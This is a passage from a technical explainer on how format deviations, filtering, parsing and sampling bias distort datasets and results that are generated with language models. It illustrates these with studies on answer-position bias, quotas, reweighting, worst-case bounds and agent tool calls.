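Separate calls make the problem worse because the model doesn't have access to its earlier answers, so any preference for a letter carries through all 1,000 calls. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models for numbers that should be 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. With separate calls, eight of the models missed the 70% by 27 to 32 percentage points, roughly the error of a model that always answers 1. When the models wrote 1,000 numbers in a single reply, none missed by more than 16 points.

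Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had more success with an instruction, probably because they requested 16 or 50 questions at a time. A model writing its sixteenth question could therefore see where it had put the first fifteen answers. They tested ten language models and five models that also read images. Without the instruction, Llama models tended to favour A for the correct answer, Qwen and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while nearly all of them underused D. Adding a sentence that asked for an approximately balanced distribution of correct answers across the questions made the distributions more even, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even split on reading-comprehension questions. Smaller models still struggled.

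When writing a multiple-choice question, a model may settle the position of the correct answer before it writes any options. In open-weight models, a small classifier could partly predict that position from the model's internal state at the end of the question. Changing that state in Llama 3.2 3B moved the correct answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

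A model can miss the requested shares even when it can describe them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one answer per call. In 200 calls it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the output. They tried five such targets, and on each, one answer accounted for at least 98% of the calls.

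One study measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended shares. This equals the share of items that would have to change category to hit the target. If the target is 70% A and the model always answers A, for example, the distance is 0.30. Across five targets, each of eight prompts that asked for one answer per call had an average distance of at least 0.43. When the prompt instead asked the model to write out the distribution in one reply, the average distance was 0.03.

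Raising the temperature doesn't correct this imbalance. On some targets, GPT-4o's log probability for its most likely answer was more than 14 above the runner-up's, which makes that answer over a million times as likely. Jang and colleagues calculate that producing a 70/30 split in such cases would need a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2. Telling the model to draw a random number first and use it to choose the answer doesn't work either, because the number isn't random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

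Post-training seems to make models worse at sampling from a target distribution. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models also sampled poorly, and each failed on two of the five targets. Most of the other evidence comes from GPT-4o, an old model, though five newer or different model families also produced certain numbers disproportionately often.

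A language model is better at suggesting a mix of topics than at drawing topics in the right proportions. If a developer doesn't know how often diaries, emails and medical records should appear among the privacy questions, for example, the program can ask the model once for a list of topics with suggested shares. The program can then draw topics according to those shares.

### Training a model to sample

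Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models to sample from a requested distribution. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. In one version of the training, called soft-target, the model learned to match the correct probability of every possible next token. In the other, it learned from many random draws. Both versions brought the models' numbers much closer to the requested distributions, including kinds of distribution that the training had left out.

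They then repeated the medical-question test from Zhao and colleagues, measuring both the balance of the answer positions and the share of replies that a program could parse. The combined measure counts an unparseable reply as a fifth outcome, alongside A, B, C and D, with an intended share of zero. The table gives results for four models before and after soft-target training.

| Model | Version | Replies that parse | Distance, parsed replies only | Distance, all replies |
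|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Original | 100% | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 14B | Trained | 100% | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 99.9% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trained | 76.7% | 0.178 | 0.262 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 100% | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trained | 21.2% | 0.061 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Original | 19.7% | 0.209 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Trained | 61.6% | 0.205 | 0.384 |

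GPT-OSS-20B shows why the fifth outcome matters. Among the replies that parsed, training cut the distance from the target by almost two-thirds, to 0.061. But 788 of the 1,000 replies no longer parsed, and the combined distance rose from 0.166 to 0.788. The remaining 212 questions are also too few to measure the improvement precisely, since the confidence interval for the 0.061 runs from 0.02 to 0.13.

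The combined measure has its own limitation, because it can hide an imbalance among the letters. When no letter exceeds its intended share of all the replies, the distance equals the share of replies that failed to parse, which is why GPT-OSS-20B's 21.2% and 0.788 add up to 1. The distance would be the same whether the losses fell evenly on the four letters or mostly on one, so both distances are worth reporting.

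The training also made many of the models worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues recommend it mainly for requests where nobody can list the valid outputs in advance. If the target shares are written down, as they are for the ethics dataset, a random number generator samples from them exactly and takes less compute.

### How filtering changes the shares

Suppose the model does write the four categories in equal numbers. The checks can still unbalance them. Let *p*ₖ be the share of the generated questions that belong to category *k*, and *r*ₖ the pass rate for that category. Out of *N* questions, *Np*ₖ belong to category *k* and *Np*ₖ*r*ₖ of those pass. Dividing by the number that pass in all categories gives the category's share of the finished dataset:

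```
share of category k = p_k r_k / (p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_n r_n)
```

The pass rates below are invented, but their order reflects how well the template suits each category. Honesty is last because its questions often include a purpose.

| Category | Generated | Pass rate | Left after filtering | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 300 | 95% | 285 | 31.7% |
| Privacy | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30.0% |
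| Property | 300 | 70% | 210 | 23.3% |
| Honesty | 300 | 45% | 135 | 15.0% |
| Total | 1,200 | 75% | 900 | 100% |

The dataset now has more than twice as many safety questions as honesty questions. The overall pass rate of 75% does not show this imbalance, because it would be the same if every category had lost 75 questions.

The denominator is the overall pass rate, so a category's share grows if its questions pass more often than average and shrinks if they pass less often. Only the ratios between the pass rates affect the shares. If a stricter parser halved all four pass rates, the dataset would shrink to 450 questions but the shares would stay the same. The balance can therefore shift even when the overall pass rate is fairly high, if one category's rate is far below the others.

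The two sources of imbalance can also cancel each other out. If a model wrote two-thirds of its questions about honesty and one-third about privacy, pass rates of 45% and 90% would leave equal numbers of each. The dataset would look balanced, even though the model had departed from the requested shares and the filter had removed more than half of the honesty questions.

Rejecting whole batches magnifies small differences in how often each category follows the format. Suppose a dataset starts with equal numbers of property and honesty questions, which follow the template 99% and 95% of the time, and that formatting errors are independent. If the program checks questions one by one, the split becomes 51% to 49%. If it discards every batch of 20 that contains an error, it keeps 82% of the property batches but only 36% of the honesty batches, and the split becomes 70% to 30%. Errors tend to cluster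 in practice, which would reduce the effect.

In a larger example from biomedicine, *BioGraphletQA* (Jonker, Martins and Matos, 2026) generated question-answer pairs from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items such as drugs and diseases. Each question came from a pattern of three to five linked items. These patterns have 29 possible shapes, and the researchers aimed for 10,000 examples of each. They obtained 269,574 patterns instead of 290,000, so some shapes had too few examples before the model had written anything.

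They then filtered the pairs in several steps:

1. They discarded 543 outputs that were not valid JSON.
2. They discarded 4,658 pairs in which the question or the answer was unusually short or long.
3. A language model judged whether the question made sense and the answer was right.

After judging, 119,856 pairs remained, about 45% of those the judge received. The judge's badly formatted verdicts were a bigger problem than badly formatted questions, since 17,101 verdicts, or 6.47%, were not usable as JSON. Format deviations in the checking step can thus remove far more items from a dataset than deviations in the generating step.

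Jonker and colleagues published the starting number of patterns and the acceptance rate for each of the 29 shapes, so anyone can apply the formula to see how far the checks changed the mix of shapes. The same figures should be reported for the length rule, because a question built from five linked items probably tends to be longer than one built from three.

### Filtering and masking give different shares

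Constrained decoding discards no outputs, but it still replaces one set of category shares with another. Suppose a prompt lets the model choose between categories A and B, and the first token of the output determines the category. Half of the outputs start with A and half with B. Without constraints, 90% of the A outputs and 30% of the B outputs are valid.

| Method | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
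| Filtering | 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% | 0.15 / 0.60 = 25% |
| Masking | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected decoding, such as ASAp or SHIM | 75% | 25% |

Filtering removes seven in ten of the B outputs and one in ten of the A outputs. Masking allows both openings and forces every output to a valid end, so it keeps the even split between them. A corrected decoder is designed to match the results of filtering, so it reproduces the imbalance that filtering creates, even if the researcher wants equal numbers of A and B.

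Masking gives 50 to 50 only under certain conditions:

- The mask has to allow both openings, and each has to lead to at least one valid output.
- All outputs have to reach their end. If forced B outputs ramble until they hit the token limit, the program loses them and B shrinks again.
- The model has to open with A and B equally often. If it opened with A 90% of the time, masking would keep the 90%.

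The masking that produces the even split also lowers the quality of some outputs. Masking works as if the model drew each token as usual and the software redrew any that were blocked. Without masking, 70% of B outputs and 10% of A outputs would contain a blocked token, so the software has to redraw at least once in those outputs. Some redraws are harmless, such as replacing a code fence with a brace. Others produce questions with both an "if" and a "when", which match the pattern but read badly.

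Filtering leaves a small category B of questions that the model wrote naturally. Masking makes B as large as A, but up to 70% of the B questions may be awkward. Masking would look better by record count alone. A person could compare 50 questions from each category to judge whether the extra B questions are worth having.

The ethics program prompts for each category separately, so masking would yield 300 questions in each. The same difference in quality would remain, however, with far more forced text in the honesty questions than in the safety questions.

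### Losses inside a category

A filter can also change the mix of questions within a category. In the example, 45% of the honesty questions pass. Suppose half of the honesty questions the model writes are about lies told for a kind purpose, and the other half are about plain deception, such as lying about one's age. The kind purpose makes the template hard to follow, so only 15% of the questions about kind lies pass, compared with 75% of those about plain deception, which averages 45%. By the same formula, questions about kind lies make up (0.5 × 0.15) / 0.45, or one-sixth, of the honesty questions that pass, down from half of those the model wrote.

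*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this kind of loss. STaD is a method for finding the step where a model goes wrong in a multi-step problem. A strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each benchmark problem into steps and writes several versions of it, each with more of the steps already solved. The researchers kept a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the right final answer on every version. This filter checks content rather than format, but it discards items in the same way.

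To measure the filter's effect, An and colleagues tested a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B, on the full benchmarks and on the problems they had kept. The last column shows its accuracy on the discarded problems, calculated from the difference between those results.

| Benchmark | Problems before and after | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on those kept | Accuracy on those discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
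| ToT, on dates and times | 1,850 → 1,448 | 30.16% | 32.45% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 → 1,176 | 88.85% | 91.24% | 69.2% |
| Math-Hard | 1,324 → 773 | 36.63% | 46.44% | 22.9% |

On Math-Hard, the small model was about twice as accurate on the kept problems as on the discarded ones. The simplest explanation is that the filter removed harder problems, since a weaker model is likely to fail on problems that the strong model can't solve reliably. In their limitations section, An and colleagues write that the kept Math-Hard problems may be easier and advise caution. In an appendix, however, they suggest that the discarded problems were mostly ambiguous or noisy, and conclude that the filtering was unbiased.

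The appendix relies partly on a comparison of topics, for which An and colleagues sorted the problems into 40 groups by meaning and compared each group's share before and after filtering. The correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.99 for ToT and 0.89 for GSM8K but only 0.68 for Math-Hard. The Math-Hard correlation is too low to support a claim that the filter preserved the mix of topics, because the original shares explain less than half of the variation in the final shares. Even if the mix of topics had stayed the same, the problems within each topic could have become easier.

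Accuracy alone can't show whether the discarded problems are difficult or faulty, because a small model fails on ambiguous problems as well as difficult ones. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded problems. If most are faulty, the filter has worked as intended. If most are clear but difficult, the filter has made the benchmark easier, and a score on it will overstate a model's ability.

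### Choosing the category in code

The most reliable way to get the right shares is to name the category in each request instead of letting the model choose, as the ethics program already does. The program should also save the category with the request before the reply arrives. Otherwise, a reply that doesn't parse has no known category, and nobody can calculate pass rates by category.

The same approach works for answer positions. The model returns the correct answer and three wrong ones in separate fields, and the program assigns the letters. For 1,000 questions, the program can take each correct answer's letter from a shuffled list containing each letter 250 times, which gives an exact split. Drawing a random letter for each question is nearly as good, though each letter's count would typically miss 250 by about 14. The prompt should prohibit options such as "both A and B" or "none of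 the above", which would stop making sense after a shuffle.

Choosing the category in code sets only the generated shares, *p*ₖ. Pass rates still differ by category, so the program needs another step to keep the dataset balanced after filtering.

### Generating to a quota

With a quota of 300 questions per category, the program keeps requesting questions until 300 have passed. A category with pass rate *r* requires generating 300/*r* questions on average.

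| Category | Pass rate | Questions needed for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95% | 316 |
| Privacy | 90% | 333 |
| Property | 70% | 429 |
| Honesty | 45% | 667 |
| Total | | 1,745 |

At one question per request, the researcher would make about 1,745 requests instead of 1,200, and 367 of the 545 extra requests would be for honesty questions. Without separate quotas, the researcher would need to generate 667 questions in every category, or 2,668 in total, and discard the surplus. The program should also limit the number of requests, because a category with a pass rate close to zero would otherwise keep it running indefinitely.

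Retries act like a quota only if the category stays fixed. If the program retries a failed honesty request with another honesty request, it gradually makes up the shortfall in that category. If the prompt lets the model choose the category and the program starts again after a failure, the new attempt is as likely to fail as the old one. The category shares then settle at 75 to 25, as in the filtering example, however many retries the program allows.

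A quota doesn't correct selection bias within a category. In the example of the kind lies, 300 accepted honesty questions would include about 50 kind lies and 250 plain deceptions, the same one-sixth as before. Each new request goes through the same filter, so the program collects more of the questions that already pass most easily. All four categories would have exactly 300 questions, which might make the remaining bias harder to suspect.

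The researcher could split the category and set a quota for each part. At pass rates of 15% for kind lies and 75% for plain deceptions, the program would need 1,000 requests to get 150 kind lies and 200 to get 150 plain deceptions. This works only for differences that the researcher has thought of. A better template might need fewer requests. If 85% of the kind lies fail with "Is it acceptable to [action] when [circumstance]?", the template doesn't suit them, and adding a slot for the purpose would raise the pass rate.

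### Reweighting and trimming

If generating more questions isn't possible, the researcher can weight each category's results by its intended share divided by its actual share. Safety questions get a weight of 25/31.7, or 0.79, and honesty questions get 25/15, or 1.67. Each category then counts for a quarter of an average over the dataset.

Weighting costs precision, because the average depends more heavily on the few honesty questions. A standard formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses this as an effective sample size:

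```
(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 900² / 981 ≈ 826
```

If answers vary by similar amounts in every category, the 900 weighted questions are about as informative as 826 unweighted ones, which is a small loss for the overall average. Weighting adds no information about honesty on its own, since that result still rests on 135 questions.

In *JT-DA*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same weights to training data for a model that analyses tables. They filtered out examples with very short answers, repetitive reasoning or too many filler words, and any that another model scored below 8.5 out of 10. The short-answer filter, at least, probably removes a larger share of lookup questions than of other categories, because the right answer to a lookup question is often a single number. They then raised the sampling weight of the categories that had become too small.

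The reported training shares still range from 31.16% for basic table operations to 0.59% for advanced data analysis. Giving all six categories an equal share would require a weight of about 28 for the smallest. Training would then use each of its examples dozens of times as often as the others, which risks making the model memorise them. By Kish's formula, these weights would also reduce the dataset's effective size to about 17% of its real size. Weights suit moderate gaps like those in the ethics example, but a category that has nearly vanished needs new examples.

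A simpler correction is to trim every category to the size of the smallest, which for the ethics dataset leaves 135 questions in each and 540 in total. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trimmed their data this way after revising each candidate example until it passed a filter or they gave up on it. They aimed for equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers but ended at 42.5% and 57.5% for one model, which suggests that even a deliberate correction needs checking afterwards.

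The table compares the options for the ethics dataset.

| Option | Questions generated | Questions kept | Honesty questions | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,200 | 900 | 135 | No |
| Trimming | 1,200 | 540 | 135 | Yes |
| Reweighting | 1,200 | 900, worth about 826 | 135 | Yes, in weighted results |
| Quotas | About 1,745 | 1,200 | 300 | Yes |

Quotas are the best choice here because generating 545 extra short questions takes very few resources. None of the four options affects which honesty questions pass the filter.

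### Publishing the losses

The finished dataset contains only the questions that passed the checks. If the researcher used quotas, the four categories have equal totals, so users can't tell that more than half of the honesty questions failed. To show these losses, the researcher can publish how many questions the program requested in each category, how many it received, and how many were left after each check. This takes one extra table and no additional model calls.

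The counts also help locate the cause. If most honesty questions fail the template's pattern, the template's wording is the cause. If they pass the pattern but a judge model rejects them, the judge may be misapplying the category. Missing replies may mean the model refused.

Publishing the rejected questions as well would let others look for losses within a category. Even a small sample is useful if it covers every category. Jonker and colleagues had an expert rate three accepted pairs and one rejected pair for each of their 29 shapes, without telling the expert which was which. The accepted pairs scored clearly higher, so the filter worked overall, but one rejected pair per shape is too few to show whether it was biased against any particular shape. For the ethics dataset, reading up to 50 rejected questions from each category would take about an hour and would show whether many of the rejected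 honesty questions were about kind lies.

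## How deviations affect later stages of a pipeline

A deviation that stops a program is easy to find, because the error message points to the record. A silent failure can change a result several stages later. Suppose the researcher has another model answer the ethics questions, and the program counts each "yes" as "acceptable". In a question reworded to "Would it be wrong to…", a "yes" means the opposite. If the model finds 80% of the acts in a category acceptable, but 30% of the questions are reversed, the program will report 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62%, even though every record is present and valid.

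### How losses multiply

Suppose the ethics pipeline has five stages. A model writes a question, a judge checks its category, another model answers it, a program extracts the answer and a second program loads it for analysis. If each stage passes 98% of what it receives, 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, of the questions reach the end, which is about 1,085 of 1,200. For 99% to reach the end, each stage would have to pass 99.8%.

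The calculation assumes that failures at different stages are independent. If the same questions tended to fail at every stage, up to 98% of questions could get through the pipeline. Differences between categories also grow with each stage. If honesty questions pass each stage 95% of the time and safety questions 99%, and each category starts with 300 questions, about 232 honesty questions and 285 safety questions remain after five stages.

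Silent faults add up in the same way. If each stage introduces an unnoticed fault into 2% of records, all 1,200 records reach the end of the pipeline, but about 115 contain at least one fault.

Retries can prevent most of the visible losses. Amit Verma's question-answering pipeline made about three model calls per run, and about a quarter of first attempts failed. If failures were independent, 43% of runs would have finished without retries. With up to three retries, 97.4% finished.

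When a comparison needs several replies about the same item, one unusable reply can remove the whole item, so the comparison loses more than the failure rate suggests. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, had language models recommend New York apartments to invented renters. In one test, Claude Opus 5 received three versions of a request from each of 55 renters, with different priorities in each version. Of the 165 replies, 8 (4.8%) were unusable, which removed 5 of the 55 renters (9.1%) from the comparison.

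### Right answers marked wrong

A scoring program that accepts answers in only one form gives no credit for correct answers in another. This can change which model appears better. If model A solves 80% of a set of problems and writes 90% of its correct answers in the expected form, it scores 72%. If model B solves 75% but writes 98% of its correct answers in that form, it scores 73.5% and ranks first.

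Galeone and colleagues' results show a more extreme reversal. Strict scoring put GPT-4o far behind Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on arithmetic, only because GPT-4o had wrapped its answers in code fences.

Removing a wrapper doesn't help when the answer itself can be written in several ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses VerifyBench, a set of questions with reference answers, model responses and human judgments of whether they match. The benchmark's creators reported that a standard rule-based checker was right on 66.95% of the easier items. Half of those responses are correct, so guessing would get 50%. The checker failed mainly on answers that were mathematically equal to the reference but written differently. If all its errors were of this kind, it rejected about two-thirds of the correct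 answers.

Language models can recognise equivalent answers better. Zhang and Martinez tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters as judges. On the easier items, the best judge was right about 95% of the time and the smallest about 55%. On the harder items, all seven accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones when the prompt left out the reference answer.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little, because it tends to make the same mistake each time. If two ratings of an item have correlation ρ, then *N* ratings are worth this many independent ones:

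```
N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)
```

For Qwen3 32B, ρ was 0.717, so ten ratings were worth 1.34 independent ones. Across all the judges and prompts on the easier items, the figure ranged from 1.07 to 1.81. A majority vote therefore won't reliably correct a judge that misreads a certain answer format.

The judges also departed from their required output format. Of 52,500 judgments, 94.2% contained a verdict that the program could read. Zhang and Martinez recalculated the error rates with the unreadable verdicts counted as acceptances, as rejections, or dropped. The choice changed the sum of a judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates by at most 0.061. The best judge's sum was 0.094, so a change of this size could matter in a close comparison between good judges.

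### Discarded replies as missing data

Dropping replies that don't parse makes the sample smaller. It can also bias the results if some answers or conditions produce more failures than others, because the remaining replies no longer represent the full set.

Lo's main experiment tested whether apartment recommendations changed with the renter's apparent identity. Three models each chose five apartments from a list of 120. The request either gave no name, used a name that suggested a white or a Black renter, or mentioned a housing voucher. Of 6,840 calls, 209 returned nothing the program could parse.

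Only 3.1% of replies were unusable, but the losses were uneven. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model with the most calls, 64 of 1,350 replies (4.74%) were unusable when the request gave no name, compared with 32 of 1,350 (2.37%) when it used a name associated with Black renters. Differences this large across the four conditions would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). The version without a name was also the baseline for every comparison, so a bias there would have affected all of them.

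### Computing worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds show how much the missing replies could change the result. To compute them, the researcher replaces every missing reply with the value that would push the result furthest in one direction, then repeats this for the other direction.

In an invented example, a model answers 300 privacy questions and 300 honesty questions with "yes" or "no", and some replies don't parse.

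| Category | Readable replies | "Yes" | Share of readable replies | If all missing replies were "no" | If all were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 285 | 171 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Honesty | 270 | 135 | 50% | 45% | 55% |

Among the readable replies, the difference is 10 percentage points. Depending on what the missing replies contained, the full difference could be as small as 2 points (57 − 55) or as large as 17 (62 − 45). In every case, the model answered "yes" more often to the privacy questions.

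The bounds are 15 points apart, the sum of the two missing shares, 5% and 10%. If only 240 honesty replies had been readable, with the same 50% of them "yes", the difference could have been anywhere from −3 to 22 points, and it would have been unclear which category received more "yes" answers.

Lo applied the method to rents, measuring how much more the recommended apartments cost than the best ones on the list. For the names associated with Black renters, this gap differed from the baseline by about $5 a month, with bounds of −$120 and +$140. Lo emphasises that all such ranges include zero, but this is weak evidence of no difference, because a range around an observed value close to zero will nearly always include zero. The width of the range is more informative, since the missing replies could hide a difference of up to about $140 a month. Chance variation alone could hide a difference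 of about $350.

Bounds of this kind account for missing replies but not for random variation. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, accounted for both by filling the gaps with the least favourable values and repeating the statistical test on the completed data. The study measured how far a new sentence moves a model's estimate of a probability. In its three main model set-ups, only 3 of 6,600 planned replies (0.05%) were still missing after one retry. The study's conclusions held even in the worst case.

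### When the bounds are too wide to settle the size of an effect

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model judges an item differently after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts in the same conversation. Of 84,088 replies from 12 models, 7.09% could not be read as either answer. The rate was 9.71% for items judged with no earlier conversation and 6.29% to 7.38% for the rest. By model, it was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 often hedged with replies such as "This depends on…".

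Temkit's main result was an effect size (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) of −0.17, with worst-case bounds of −0.025 and −0.32. Both bounds are negative, but the largest possible effect is about 13 times the smallest.

Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because each assumes that all 5,965 unreadable replies pushed the result the same way. But the missing replies probably weren't typical, since a model is more likely to hedge on borderline items. Temkit found that the effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's verdict was uncertain (−0.36) as on items where it was consistent (−0.15), so dropping the hedged replies may have made the effect look smaller.

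### When the losses follow the questions

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small open-weight models to simulate people answering the European Social Survey, with 42 questions and 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. In one version of the prompt, the model had to answer as the person described, and in the other it had to predict how that person would respond.

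Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable number in 99.99% of its replies to the first version of the prompt and 77.28% of its 863,100 replies to the second. Some of the unusable replies contained no digit, and others contained numbers far outside the scale. Llama also wrote code, listed the whole scale instead of choosing from it, or continued the prompt. Almost all of Qwen 2.5 7B's replies to both versions parsed correctly.

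Wang compared simulated country averages with the real ones across countries and found a median correlation of 0.17 for Llama 2. Keeping only the questions with more than 80% usable replies left 19 of the 42 and cut that correlation to about zero. Most failures were on questions with wide scales, such as 0 to 10, which the models otherwise simulated best. Dropping the questions with few usable replies therefore made the remaining sample less representative.

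Looser parsing didn't solve the problem either. About 23% of the rejected replies contained a number within the scale, and Wang tried four other extraction rules, such as taking the last number in the reply. None changed the median correlation by more than 0.013, while two identical runs typically differed by 0.060 on a question. Wang therefore stopped drawing conclusions from that version of the Llama data. With 23% of replies missing, worst-case bounds would have been too wide to be much use.

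### A parser that favoured one answer

When a parser misreads a reply, it records a wrong answer rather than missing data. Temkit's first parser checked for signs of "no" before signs of "yes". Its patterns for "no" were also broader, including the single word "avoid", while those for "yes" required particular phrases. It therefore tended to count mixed replies as "no".

Temkit rewrote the parser to apply the same rules to "yes" and "no" answers and ran it on the same 75,898 replies. The new parser changed 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes", and the main effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. The effect for judgments about online comments grew from −0.07 to −0.12. The share of unreadable replies fell only from 8.32% to 7.85%, so a developer who monitored only the pass rate would have had no reason to suspect the parser.

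A person could have found the fault by comparing a sample of the parsed replies with the recorded answers. About 2.2% of the replies changed from "no" to "yes", so a random sample of 100 would have had about an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

### Settling the rules in advance

A researcher who adjusts the parser after seeing the results may, even unintentionally, choose the version that supports the expected conclusion. Jhang revised a parser after a trial run but looked only at the types of format failure, not at the probabilities in the replies. The model had sometimes written the label "Probability:" in a heading as well as in the answer, and had sometimes listed its estimates twice. The revised parser read the last complete answer.

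| Model | First attempts read by the old parser | By the revised parser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 58% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% |

With the old parser, a comparison of the three models would have used nearly all of one model's data but only slightly more than half of another's.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, wrote their rules for failures before collecting the main data. Twelve models each had to choose one of five hotels and return the choice as JSON. The plan had these steps:

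1. Ask again up to twice, with a stricter reminder about the format.
2. Record any reply that still fails as a parse failure and exclude it from the main analysis.
3. Test statistically whether failures depend on the hotels' features, the description of the traveller, the wording of the prompt or the model.
4. If a model fails more than 5% of the time, report worst-case bounds and flag that model.

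The third step would have detected the uneven losses in Lo's data. The plan also included a pilot of 50 trials per model to check parse rates. Fifty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so the pilot was too small to confirm that a model would stay under the 5% limit. The main experiment, with 3,024 trials per model, was large enough to confirm this.

The ethics researcher could apply the same plan to the answers to the questions, using question category as a feature in the third step. If honesty questions produced more unreadable answers, the researcher should report bounds for that category.

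### Training on data with deviations

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to match how often each token follows each context in the training data, so the model learns the data's mistakes too. If 16% of the ethics questions departed from the template and a model learned the dataset perfectly, it would depart from the template about 16% of the time. It would also write a preface such as "Here is your question:" about as often as the preface appears in the data.

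In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, training models on random draws from a distribution brought their own draws closer to it, which supports the general mechanism. Fine-tuning can also damage a format it was not meant to change, as the other training method in those experiments did to GPT-OSS-20B's medical questions.

Filtering the training data removes the visible deviations, but it can shift the balance between categories. The researcher should therefore check the template and the category counts before training, and measure the trained model's pass rate on new requests afterwards.

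### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor. A tool call is a structured record that names the tool and gives its inputs, so a format deviation can prevent an action as well as spoil a dataset.

Small failure rates matter more for agents because agents take many steps. In *Beyond Successful Play*, the study of models playing games, at least 24 of 5,000 decisions were broken JSON, or about 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 decisions in a task has a 38% chance of producing broken JSON at least once. Without a repair rule like the one in that study, the agent would have to retry or stop.

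### Updates to models and software

A parser written for one model can fail on its successor. In Temkit's study, the same parser read nearly all of one model's replies but missed more than a quarter of another's. Temkit also notes that some model names don't identify a fixed version. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" led to DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026. A provider can later point such a name to a different model without the developer changing anything.

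Newer models aren't always better at keeping a format. GPT-5.5 matched the schema slightly less often than GPT-5.4 on Interfaze's leaderboard, and GPT-5.4 nano was far less accurate than GPT-5 nano under the same XML grammar in *The Format Tax*. Checking only the format would have missed most of that drop in accuracy, because GPT-5.4 nano's placeholders fit the grammar.

A single unexpected character can also break a parser. In Jhang's study, 501 of 1,400 replies from GPT-OSS-120B contained unusual space characters, such as the non-breaking space, which look like ordinary spaces on screen. The program replaced them before parsing, and 7 replies would have failed to parse without this step. None of the three other model set-ups tested alongside it needed the replacement.

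The software around a model can change too. Jhang ran those four set-ups through a command-line program that updated itself from version 1.3.5 to 1.4.0 partway through a trial run, so Jhang discarded the partial results and started again. The study's own software compared the program's version, its permission settings and the reported model name with a baseline before and after every call, and stopped if anything had changed.

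Such checks expose changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they can be too sensitive. An earlier version of Jhang's check covered the whole settings file, so unrelated edits by other software kept stopping the run. Jhang narrowed the check to the permission settings and had to restart the trial run a second time.

For the ethics pipeline, the researcher could record the exact model version with every reply and request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Rerunning a set of 300 saved requests after each update would show whether the pass rate had changed. Reading 30 replies from each run by hand could also reveal placeholders and misread answers that the pass rate does not reflect.
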